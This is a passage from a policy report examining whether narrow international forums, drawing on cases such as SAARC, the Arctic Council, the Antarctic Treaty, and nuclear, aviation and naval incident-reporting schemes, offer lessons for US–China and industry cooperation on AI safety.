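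Some of this cooperation has moved closer to the disputes. In 2018 the ASEAN ministers adopted voluntary guidelines for encounters between military aircraft, meant to prevent a collision that could start a crisis. Soldiers who had worked together on typhoon relief may have found such rules easier to write. But the region had also seen several dangerous encounters, and the United States and China had already agreed on similar rules, so the ministers might have acted without the earlier exercises.

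The groups have also kept working when their ministers disagreed. In November 2015 the ministers and their partners abandoned a joint declaration because they couldn't agree whether to mention the South China Sea. The specialists could plan another exercise without settling that question. Their work has made accidents less likely without changing any government's claims, and rivals in AI could reasonably hope for something similar from engineers who compare containment methods.

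### Did avoidance keep the peace?

Scholars disagree about how much credit ASEAN's methods deserve. Amitav Acharya argued in *Constructing a Security Community in Southeast Asia* (2001) that members had developed shared habits of restraint that made war between them less likely. David Martin Jones and Michael Smith replied in "Making Process, Not Progress" (2007) that ASEAN mostly produced more meetings and couldn't constrain a powerful state such as China. Michael Leifer, writing in 1996, thought the ASEAN Regional Forum depended on a stable balance of power and could not create one.

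Pacific Forum (2019) credited the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) with building confidence among very different members. It judged the ARF a success by most standards, but not by the goals its founders had set in 1995.

ASEAN's five founders have not gone to war with one another since 1967, but it is hard to explain why. The worst conflict among them, between Indonesia and Malaysia, had ended the year before, and American military power and rapid economic growth also gave governments reasons to avoid fighting. The habit of restraint has limits, since Thailand and Cambodia, both members, fought along their border in 2025.

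Acharya may well be right, but his argument gives little support to the claim about spillover. If members stayed at peace by leaving their disputes alone, cooperation never reached those disputes. South-East Asia's experience is therefore encouraging for someone who wants an AI forum mainly to keep rivals calm, but much less so for someone who expects talks on testing to lead to limits on weapons.

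### The American and Chinese sequence

In outline, the US–China talks on AI seem to follow the pattern Haas described, in which cooperation spreads from easy subjects to hard ones. The two governments held a general discussion of risks in May 2024, agreed on human control of nuclear weapons that November, and set up an incident channel in 2026. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the nuclear agreement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could do something about AI together (Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026)).

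The United States and China, however, reached an agreement on nuclear weapons before they had exchanged any testing methods, which doesn't fit the idea that cooperation starts with narrow subjects. Leaders also began each phase. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) traced the Geneva talks to a meeting between Biden and Xi the previous year. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but they didn't seem interested, and official talks lapsed. Officials who had found the work useful evidently could not keep it going without support from above.

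An outside shock then revived the talks. In Geneva, Chinese delegates had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. By May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, both governments were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented abilities to break into computer systems. This resembles the sudden common danger that Haas thought could move very different states to act. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead also made it easier for him to approve talks.

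Precedent may still have played a part. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is accurate, Trump and Xi extended a principle from nuclear weapons to military decisions more generally, and they probably found it easier to broaden existing wording than to negotiate new wording. But nobody has shown that work on the first promise created a need for the wider one. Leaders' choices and the shock of a new model explain most of the sequence. Haas probably would not have expected the theory to explain this case, since he later limited it largely to industrial democracies with strong interest groups, and China is not one.

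### What would settle the question for AI

To tell whether cooperation spreads from easy subjects to hard ones, an observer would need to know who asked for each new subject and why, as well as when a forum added it.

| Question | Evidence for spillover | Evidence for leaders' choices or outside shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the harder subject? | Engineers or officials who couldn't finish the earlier task without it | Leaders preparing for a summit, or governments reacting to an accident |
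| What happens when leaders change or relations worsen? | The work continues and still widens | The work stops until leaders want it again |
| Which subjects do members add? | Some on which their interests had conflicted | Only those on which their interests already agreed |
| How do similar rivals without earlier cooperation behave? | They reach fewer hard agreements | They reach about as many |

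The comparison with similar rivals would be the most convincing evidence but is the hardest to get. There is only one pair of AI superpowers, and companies that choose to cooperate on easy subjects may have been more willing to cooperate on hard ones from the start.

The Frontier Model Forum is a cleaner test than the governments because its members agreed on a written scope in March 2025 and its membership has not changed since. Their reported move from jailbreaks to distillation is weak evidence that cooperation spreads to harder subjects, since all of them lose when an outsider copies their models. The evidence would be stronger if they began to share information about their own accidents or release dates, and could point to earlier exchanges that had failed without it. The Forum could publish when and why it extends its scope each time without revealing secrets.

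The US–China incident channel could test functional spillover fairly soon. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge points out that each government would first have to require its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. If officials trying to run the channel find that they need such rules and persuade both governments to adopt them, one limited agreement will have produced another in the way Haas described. If the governments leave the channel without reliable information from companies, they will be treating it much as the six treated their railway charges.

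## Does leaving disputes out protect a forum in a crisis?

A forum that only covers easy subjects can still be worth having if its members keep meeting when relations turn bad. Supporters of a narrow agenda often expect this, reasoning that members who leave disputes out will have less to quarrel about in meetings, so the forum will survive until they need it.

This reasoning works best for quarrels over something the forum itself has taken up. The French delegate walked out of the South Pacific Conference because the other delegates were discussing France's nuclear tests, and would presumably have stayed if they hadn't been. But a crisis can also start outside the forum, and a government may then decide it can't be seen meeting with the country responsible, whatever is on the agenda. An exclusion clause can do little about that, except give governments an argument for treating the forum's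 work as separate from the crisis.

### South Asia's missing summits

Article X of SAARC's charter excludes bilateral and contentious issues from its deliberations and requires unanimity for decisions at every level. The two rules reassured India, which had feared that its smaller neighbours would combine against it. They also meant that members couldn't discuss a quarrel between two of them, even though either of the two could block any decision.

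SAARC's members did sign a free-trade agreement in 2004, which took effect in 2006, according to *SAARC's Revival Dilemma* (Bhuyan, 2026). ABP Live's *Why SAARC Should (But Can't) Be Revived* also lists a shared university in New Delhi, a visa scheme, and regional bodies that still work on agriculture, energy and tuberculosis. The members even agreed on a convention against terrorism, a subject they could handle as long as they kept it general. Despite the trade agreement, trade among them has remained at only about 5% of their total trade.

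The summits were unreliable from the start. The charter calls for one every year, but the leaders held only 18 in the first three decades. The Indian politician Manish Tewari writes in *Kathmandu, Islamabad and a Decade of Silence* that members postponed 11 of those. Some delays had ordinary causes, such as a host's lack of money. But in the late 1980s Sri Lanka refused to host until Indian troops left the country, which was the kind of bilateral dispute that the charter excludes.

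On 18 September 2016, gunmen attacked an Indian army base at Uri in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and was due to host that year's SAARC summit in Islamabad. India told Nepal, which held the chair, that cross-border terrorism had made the summit impossible. Four other members also withdrew, and Pakistan postponed it. The leaders last met in Kathmandu on 26–27 November 2014 (The Pioneer's *Maldives ready to help revive SAARC* (2026)).

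Work at lower levels lasted longer. Foreign ministers met informally at the UN until 2021, when they could not agree on who should speak for Afghanistan after the Taliban took power. Tewari reports that committees of officials still meet and that members still pay their dues.

Some members want to resume SAARC summits. In July 2026 the president of the Maldives offered to mediate, but an Indian spokesman replied that "cooperation does require goodwill", plainly meaning Pakistan's. India had not changed its position by late October, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Members push to revive SAARC, but India holds firm* (2026).

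Commentators disagree about whether the exclusion clause is to blame. *Omission of bilateral issues from discusssions is its greatest stumbling block* (2014), a Gulf News editorial published during the Kathmandu summit, argued that SAARC could not make much progress while it ignored its members' main quarrels. *Killing Saarc*, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that no member has a veto over the annual summit and that anyone who demands the settlement of a dispute before attending is introducing a matter that Article X excludes.

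Dawn may be right about the text, but a charter can't make a prime minister attend a summit. The Gulf News view has a different weakness. India has long insisted on dealing with Kashmir directly with Pakistan, so it probably would not have joined a body that could discuss the dispute. The clause may therefore have allowed SAARC to form but not made it durable.

SAARC's leaders had met under the same charter in Kathmandu in January 2002, even though India and Pakistan had massed troops on their border after an attack on India's parliament. At the January 2004 summit in Islamabad, the Indian and Pakistani leaders also held their own talks and agreed to resume a formal dialogue that covered Kashmir. Ahmad's *SAARC Summits 1985–2016* points out that summits gave leaders a chance to discuss bilateral issues in informal meetings. When the summits stopped, India and Pakistan lost one of their more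 convenient places to discuss the disputes that SAARC itself could not take up.

India has since put more effort into BIMSTEC, a grouping around the Bay of Bengal that includes five SAARC members but not Pakistan. According to NDTV's *The SAARC Freeze*, Pakistan's absence is the main attraction. India has in effect excluded the other party to the dispute instead of the dispute itself, which makes the forum easier to work in but means India can't meet Pakistan there.

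### The Arctic Council after Crimea and Ukraine

The Arctic Council's eight members are Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. A footnote in its founding declaration excludes military security from its agenda, a subject the United States in particular did not want the Council to discuss. The members could discuss any other issue of common interest, with an emphasis on the environment and sustainable development.

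The members used this freedom to negotiate three legally binding agreements:

- In 2011 they divided the Arctic into areas and made one country responsible for coordinating search and rescue in each.
- In 2013 they agreed to help one another prepare for and respond to oil spills at sea.
- In 2017 they made it easier for scientists to cross borders with their equipment and samples.

Russian and American officials helped lead all three negotiations. The rescue agreement came fairly close to the excluded subject, because armed forces do much of the flying in Arctic rescues. It also touched on territory, since countries might treat a line between rescue areas as a border, so the negotiators wrote that the lines did not affect any country's boundaries or sovereign rights.

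Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 was the Council's first serious crisis, and most of its work continued. Canada, which held the chair, skipped a meeting in Moscow, but the members kept negotiating and signed the science agreement three years later. Supporters of exclusion can fairly cite this, because a council responsible for military security would have found it much harder to avoid Crimea.

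The footnote did not help in the same way after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. On 3 March the other seven members said they would not travel to Russia for meetings and were pausing their participation in the Council and all its subsidiary bodies. They said that respect for sovereignty and territorial integrity underpinned the Council's work. The dispute had not come from an agenda item, so dropping one would not have ended it.

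The work returned slowly, starting with the parts that needed the least contact:

| Date | What resumed |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | The seven restarted projects that did not involve Russia |
| May 2023 | Russia handed the chair to Norway at a meeting held largely online |
| August 2023 | All eight agreed on rules for conducting working-group business in writing |
| February 2024 | All eight agreed to let working groups begin meeting again by video |

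The narrow scope probably helped this recovery, because specialists could exchange papers on pollution without implying that their governments had made peace. But the interruption still harmed research. Russia has about half of the Arctic's coastline, and a project on thawing ground or migrating birds loses a great deal of data without it.

By 2022, military tension in the Arctic was higher than when the Council began, and there was no regional body where all eight Arctic countries could discuss military security, which the Council excluded. Their senior military commanders had once met separately, but the other countries stopped inviting Russia after 2014.

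### How the Antarctic Treaty came through a war

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In December 1959 these three and nine other countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed a treaty that did more than leave the dispute off an agenda.

Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) lets a country sign without giving up its territorial claim or accepting anyone else's. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. If Britain builds a research station on land that Argentina also claims, the station doesn't change either country's legal case, so Argentina has less reason to object or to build its own station nearby in response.

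As well as neutralising the dispute over territory, the treaty regulates military activity, a subject the Arctic Council avoids. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and requires countries to announce their expeditions in advance. Its leading members can send observers to any station at any time, so each side can check on the other.

Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory, on 2 April 1982 tested the Antarctic Treaty. The treaty applies only south of 60° South, and the Falklands lie at about 52° South, but every British research station in Antarctica stood on land that Argentina claimed. Six days later, the British embassy in Washington asked the United States to seek assurances from Argentina that it would leave the stations alone.

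A State Department memorandum of 14 April put the chance of Argentine action in Antarctica at no more than one in ten, even if fighting broke out around the Falklands. The estimate excluded the case of major Argentine naval losses, which might drive Argentina to strike wherever it could. On 2 May a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, killing more than 300 Argentine sailors, but Argentina still did not attack the Antarctic stations.

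The memorandum gives several reasons for this restraint. Under Article IV, seizing a station would not have advanced Argentina's claim. It would also have brought no military advantage and angered the 24 other parties to the treaty, including the Soviet Union. Argentina also wanted a share in the rules then being drawn up for Antarctic fish and minerals. Article IV was therefore one restraint among several, and nobody can tell how much it mattered by itself.

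The two countries also kept meeting about Antarctica during the war. On 25 May, the day Argentine aircraft sank the destroyer HMS *Coventry*, delegates from both countries attended the opening in Hobart, Australia, of a new commission on Antarctic marine life, CCAMLR. According to CCAMLR's *Rapport de la premiere reunion de la Commission* (1982), Argentina deposited its ratification of the founding convention three days later. Three of Argentina's six delegates came from the foreign ministry's Antarctic and Malvinas Directorate, Malvinas being the Argentine name for the Falkland Islands, over which the war was being fought.

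The commission agreed on its rules, staff and budget, and ended its meeting on 11 June, three days before the Argentine forces in the Falklands surrendered. In the last week of the meeting, British and Argentine scientists described their national research to the same committee (CCAMLR's *Report of the First Meeting of the Scientific Committee* (1982)).

CCAMLR is part of the Antarctic Treaty system. The treaty's regular meetings took place every two years, and none fell in 1982, but its leading members opened special talks on mining in Wellington on 14 June. Argentina submitted a paper on the legal nature of Antarctic ice, even though New Zealand had broken off diplomatic relations with it over the invasion of the Falkland Islands. The participants reached no agreement on mining, but they agreed on a procedure and arranged to continue the talks in January (Hansard, 1982). That November,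 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, told Parliament that her government was satisfied with the treaty and would continue to support it (Hansard's *Antarctic Treaty*).

This is the best case for setting a dispute aside, but it supports Article IV's method more than it supports silence. An AI forum could borrow that method. For example, the United States and China could state in writing that taking part in joint work on testing does not imply accepting chip export controls or conceding anything on them. Such a sentence would require little of either government. It would not stop either from worrying about what the other learned, because an agreement can't freeze knowledge the way it can freeze a legal claim.

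### Talks suspended over Taiwan

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory. Within days China responded with eight measures, listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). China cancelled three sets of military talks, including meetings on safety at sea and in the air. It also suspended climate change talks and cooperation on drugs, cross-border crime, criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.

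Most of these subjects had nothing to do with Taiwan, and several seemed likely to benefit everyone. That may be part of why China chose them. A government that wants to show anger without risking war needs to stop something the other side values, and the United States badly wanted Chinese help against fentanyl. Choosing a useful and uncontroversial subject can therefore make talks a more attractive target when a crisis starts outside them.

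Kimmel notes that earlier crises also led to a major pullback, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision of an American surveillance plane with a Chinese jet in 2001.

Presidents Biden and Xi revived the talks, starting in November 2022 with an agreement to resume climate talks about three months after their suspension. Their November 2023 summit restored military contacts, according to *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* (Kuramitsu, 2024). A new working group on drugs met in January 2024. The defence policy talks were held that month for the first time since September 2021 (Pentagon, 2024). The maritime safety talks resumed in April 2024, having last been held in December 2021 (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). Officers whose job was to prevent collisions therefore went more than two years without a meeting, when tension around Taiwan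 was unusually high.

Defense Secretary Austin's failed call during the balloon dispute is even harder to reconcile with the expectation that a narrow purpose will keep a channel open. Austin requested the call on 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot the balloon down. China declined it, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023). Five days later, a Chinese military spokesman said the American action had failed to create "a proper atmosphere for dialogue", according to The Washington Times (2023).

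A crisis line has almost no agenda left to narrow. It is meant to let two governments talk when the atmosphere is bad, yet China gave the bad atmosphere as its reason for not talking. The United States had also put off talks to make a point. The day before the shootdown, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon.

Routine messages may survive a crisis better than calls between ministers. In 2023 Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States but said it would keep giving advance notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Duty officers exchange these notices routinely, so no minister has to agree to speak to an adversary.

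### Putting numbers on the choice

Leaving a dispute off the agenda can help a forum a great deal or harm it, depending on how much the exclusion lowers the risk of breakdown. The following calculation illustrates this with numbers invented for this report.

Suppose a forum produces benefits worth *V* a year, and each year there is a probability *q* that it breaks down permanently. It is sure of its first year, has a probability of 1 − *q* of reaching a second, (1 − *q*)² of reaching a third, and so on. Its expected value over its whole life is

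*V* + *V*(1 − *q*) + *V*(1 − *q*)² + … = *V*/*q*.

Suppose the forum is worth 10 a year without a particular dispute on its agenda. Discussing the dispute would add 8 a year but raise the yearly risk of breakdown to 0.20. Whether the members should discuss it depends on the risk of breakdown if they leave it out.

| Agenda | Value per year | Yearly risk | Total value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dispute excluded, and harmless once excluded | 10 | 0.05 | 200 |
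| Dispute excluded, but still a threat from outside | 10 | 0.17 | 59 |
| Dispute included | 18 | 0.20 | 90 |

Members should leave the dispute out if doing so makes it harmless, since the forum is then worth 200 rather than 90. If the dispute can still wreck the forum from outside, leaving it out lowers the forum's value to 59, so they should include it. Exclusion is worthwhile only if it keeps the risk below about 0.11. Above that, the added protection is too small to justify giving up 8 a year. In general, a dispute belongs on the agenda when including it multiplies the forum's yearly value by more than it multiplies the risk.

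The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, that a benefit in ten years counts as much as one today, and that discussing the dispute is useful from the start. The most important assumption is that a breakdown is permanent, which was not true of the Arctic Council or the US–China military talks.

Suppose instead that the forum resumes after an average of *D* years. It then runs for about 1/*q* years between interruptions, so its average value is roughly *V*/(1 + *qD*) a year. If interruptions last two years, a forum that includes the dispute averages 12.9 a year and one that excludes it averages 9.1, even when exclusion cuts the yearly risk of a breakdown from 0.20 to 0.05. Inclusion remains the better choice until interruptions last about seven years. The US–China military talks resumed well within that time, but SAARC has not held a summit for twelve years. Members therefore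 have more reason to exclude a dispute if they think a breakdown would be hard to repair.

A crisis line provides most of its value in bad years, so an interruption of even a week may remove most of that value. Reliability therefore matters more than it appears to from the averages. But if a member wouldn't join without an exclusion, as India probably would not have joined SAARC, the total for the wider agenda is zero, not 90. The exclusion is then worth accepting even if it gives no protection in a crisis.

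Nobody can yet fill in the table with real figures. SAARC had one lasting breakdown of its summits in its first 31 years, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the yearly risk of about 0.1% to 17%. That range includes risks at which excluding disputes is clearly right and others at which it is clearly wrong.

### Hosts, and other explanations

Some of these forums survived one crisis but stopped meeting during another under the same founding text, so the text can't explain the difference. Part of the difference comes from where they met.

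| Crisis | Forum | Host or chair | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falklands War, 1982 | Antarctic marine commission | Australia | Britain and Argentina both attended |
| Attack on India's parliament, December 2001 | SAARC | Nepal | The summit took place in January |
| Annexation of Crimea, 2014 | Arctic Council | Canada | Most work continued; Canada skipped a meeting in Moscow |
| Uri attack, 2016 | SAARC | Pakistan | No summit since |
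| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | Arctic Council | Russia | All meetings stopped; work resumed in stages |

In both forums that stopped, the country others blamed for the crisis held the chair or was about to host. A leader who visits a rival's capital days after an attack appears to forgive it, and meeting in a third country weakens that impression. Rivals in AI could easily take this precaution by meeting somewhere neutral, as the United States and China did in Geneva in 2024. But the two governments held all three of their high-level meetings of autumn 2026 in each other's countries, where either could protest by refusing to travel.

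The pattern has exceptions. Nepal was also due to host a SAARC summit in November 1999, but the members postponed it for more than two years after a military coup in Pakistan. The 2022 invasion of Ukraine was also a far larger war than the seizure of Crimea, so the other seven Arctic Council members might have walked out whichever country held the chair.

The worst interruptions in these cases all began outside the forum, which is what we would expect even if exclusion clauses worked. A clause that prevented a quarrel inside the forum would leave no walkout to record, so the remaining failures would be the ones it could never have prevented. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how many internal quarrels the members avoided. They do show that avoiding such quarrels is not enough, because governments will stop even work they find useful when a crisis elsewhere is serious enough.

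Three founding texts and one pair of rivals are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. A better test would compare more forums, with and without exclusion clauses, after crises of similar severity between their members. It would have to include the crises that forums survived, which attract less attention than those that stopped a forum. It would also have to allow for the possibility that countries with the worst relations are the ones that insist on exclusions, which would make the clauses look less effective than they are.

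Government records could show whether officials considered the clause when deciding whether to attend. For the Falklands War, some of the answer may be in a 1982 British Foreign Office file, *Effect of the Falkland Islands conflict on the Antarctic Treaty*, held by The National Archives at Kew in London. The file was opened in 2012 but has not yet been digitised.

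## Will rivals report their own accidents to each other?

Members of a forum that keeps meeting through a crisis may still learn little if they don't report their own accidents. A company that admits a failure can lose customers, invite a lawsuit or attract a regulator's attention, while most of the benefit goes to competitors who avoid the same mistake.

Nuclear operators, pilots, banks and the American and Soviet navies faced this problem before AI developers. Some of them discussed their failures fairly openly, though often because others would have found out anyway.

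### Nuclear plants and their inspectors

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, set up after the 2010 spill, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

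INPO inspects plants rather than waiting for them to report their own problems. When the commission studied it, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each of 66 American sites every two years. A third of each team were permanent inspectors, another third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other power companies for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks reviewing data the plant had sent and two more on site. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website after removing the plant's name.

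INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the companies' chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant has received a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. One former executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

The companies also have a financial reason to cooperate. Their mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants and the cost of power interruptions, charges less for sites with top grades. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight. None had done so by 2011.

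The public does not see INPO's grades. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by congressional investigators, describes how INPO shared its evaluations with the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read the evaluations but could not take copies or use them as a basis for regulatory action. The law separately required plants to report significant events to the NRC, which published those reports. INPO's analysis and criticism therefore stayed confidential, while much of the factual record was public.

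The arrangement still kept some information from the public. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case concerned badly set relief valves at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even if they duplicated INPO's warnings.

### When peer pressure was too slow

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes self-regulation in the nuclear industry as a surprising success. The title refers to the companies' dependence on one another, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Rees found that before Three Mile Island, each company had behaved like "an island unto itself".

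The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how slowly this pressure could work. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting pervasive safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, arranged more inspections and met with officials of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. But the plant kept running until the NRC shut it down on 31 March 1987, more than two years later.

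At least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the control room were asleep at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Shutting the plant down cost the company about $250 million. In 1988 a panel of industry experts convened by INPO condemned the company's recovery plan, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

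The oil spill commission treats Peach Bottom as the case that established INPO's power. The case supports having a regulator at least as well, because INPO knew about the trouble early and its private warnings were not enough. After 1987, an executive who received a bad grade from INPO would have known what might follow.

The industry's record improved over INPO's first three decades, with fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and lower radiation exposure. But the NRC was enforcing its own rules throughout, and plant design and training also improved, so nobody can say how much INPO contributed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has criticised some INPO inspections as too lenient and asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

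### Accidents that cross borders

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet authorities took nearly three days to disclose the accident, while radioactive material was spreading across Europe. By September, governments had negotiated a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and 50 countries signed it at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

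The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a government to immediately notify affected countries of an accident that has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter to another country's safety. The government can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which it must also inform. The convention covers reactors, fuel plants and the transport of nuclear waste, among other facilities and activities. Each country must name a contact who is available at all times. The American and Chinese governments have not yet published this detail for their AI incident channel.

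The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* leaves nuclear weapons off its list of accidents that states must report. Under Article 3, states "may notify" other kinds of accidents, but they don't have to. India signed but complained that fallout is equally damaging whether its source is civil or military, according to the declarations collected with the text. To meet such objections, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to disclose weapons accidents that appeared likely to affect a neighbour. Britain put its promise in writing when it signed.

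Omitting weapons made it easier for the nuclear powers to sign the convention, and the separate promise restored some of the lost coverage. But other governments can't easily enforce such a promise, and the notifying government has to recognise that its accident will cross a border. The head of the Soviet delegation blamed the delay in reporting Chernobyl on a failure to understand the scale of the accident. If that was true, a legal duty might not have produced a much earlier warning.

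In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied an accident there. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to be dangerous, so the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident may not have required a report. Even so, other governments learned of the release from their own instruments, as Sweden had learned of Chernobyl.

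### Pilots who report themselves

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the crew that crashed worked for another airline and never received the warning.

The following year the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a confidential reporting programme and asked NASA, the space agency, to run it. The FAA can fine pilots or suspend their licences, so it expected people to be more open with an organisation that had no such power. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send NASA an account of anything they think made flying less safe. NASA returns the part of the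 form that names the sender, without keeping a copy, and deletes other details that could identify the people involved. The FAA says nobody's confidentiality has been breached under NASA's management.

People who report also get limited protection from punishment. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the mistake was inadvertent, the pilot has no recorded violation in the past five years, and the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that reveal a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

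The programme now receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK*. NASA has sent more than 8,150 safety alerts to organisations that could act on them. These figures show that people are willing to report, but they don't measure how safe flying is. NASA does not verify the reports, and *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), acknowledges that many pilots file them to obtain the waiver. This selfish motive does little harm, because a true account of a mistake is just as useful to other pilots whatever the reason for filing it.

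The reporters are individuals describing their own work, and they don't need permission from an airline's lawyers. A forum in which companies report to one another also has to overcome the caution of the companies' lawyers.

### The airlines' joint safety team

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings together government agencies, industry associations and aerospace companies to study accidents and other safety data, identify the largest risks and agree on measures to reduce them. The team grew out of alarm about flying. In 1997, soon after two major American crashes, a White House commission set a goal of cutting accidents by 80% within a decade, according to AVweb's *Some Say FAA Safety Goals Achieved*.

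The result was close to the goal on one measure. Bolt Flight's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (Cast)* cites an FAA figure that the fatality risk of American commercial aviation fell 83% between 1998 and 2008, and credits the team's work along with better aircraft technology and regulation. Some of the fall may also have happened without any new policy, since the goal was set after two bad crashes and accident rates often fall after an unusually bad period.

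Fatal airline accidents are so rare that a single crash can change the statistics substantially. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team measures fatality risk in full planeloads, so a crash that kills everyone aboard counts as 1 and one that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. Its *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) lists 65 accidents totaling 13.9 full planeloads over 23 years, or about 0.6 a year. One crash with no survivors therefore exceeds the average annual total.

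Such a crash happened in January 2025, when a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing everyone aboard both aircraft. Investigators found records of more than 15,000 occasions since late 2021 when helicopters and airliners around that airport had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of these occasions, they were far closer. Nobody with the power to change the helicopter route had acted on these records in time.

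### Many readers, few contributors

In 1998 the US government encouraged banks, power companies and other important industries to set up *information sharing and analysis centres*. Members send technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a server hackers are using, to their industry's centre, which warns the other members. Victims can usually leave out their names and losses. In 2015 Congress gave companies that shared such signs protection from some lawsuits and antitrust claims.

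Members join mainly for the warnings, which they receive whether or not they supply any. The centres publish little about who contributes, but a related government programme illustrates the problem. In June 2018 the news site Nextgov reported that only six companies and other organisations outside the federal government were sending threat information to the Department of Homeland Security's automated exchange, while about 190 were receiving it. One contributor could have been passing on findings from many companies, so the count may understate how much companies shared.

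Even so, this information was easy to share because it described what attackers had done, and a company could send it without explaining its own mistakes. An AI developer that reported an escaped model would have more to lose than a bank that passes on a hacker's address.

### Two navies that watched each other

The closest case to the US–China incident channel is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 25 May 1972. In the 1960s, their warships began to meet more often, and crews harassed one another with close passes and mock attacks. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staff negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions.

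The agreement dealt directly with the dangerous behaviour. Crews could no longer simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other navy's ships, for example. A ship shadowing another had to stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision, but the agreement set no fixed distance, so captains still had to use their judgement. The United States insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines. Both navies depended on keeping their submarines' movements secret, so discussing such encounters would have been awkward. American and Russian submarines collided in 1992 and again in 1993.

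The navies sent complaints through their attachés in each other's capitals and met once a year to review them. Each navy mostly reported the other's conduct. An American captain had little reason to hide a close pass that a Soviet crew had photographed, and the annual meeting gave each navy a chance to explain itself.

In April 1980 the United States complained of eight incidents involving the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan four months earlier, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, a Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the right place to seek redress. The Americans attended in May but declined the more lavish social events, and their hosts kept pointing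 out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Both navies changed their behaviour in response to complaints. In 1983 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said that the Soviets had stopped several kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them, and that the Americans had changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation (2016). Outsiders can't easily check how much they fell, because the navies kept the details of their reviews private. American involvement in Vietnam, which had brought the two fleets together, also ended during those years.

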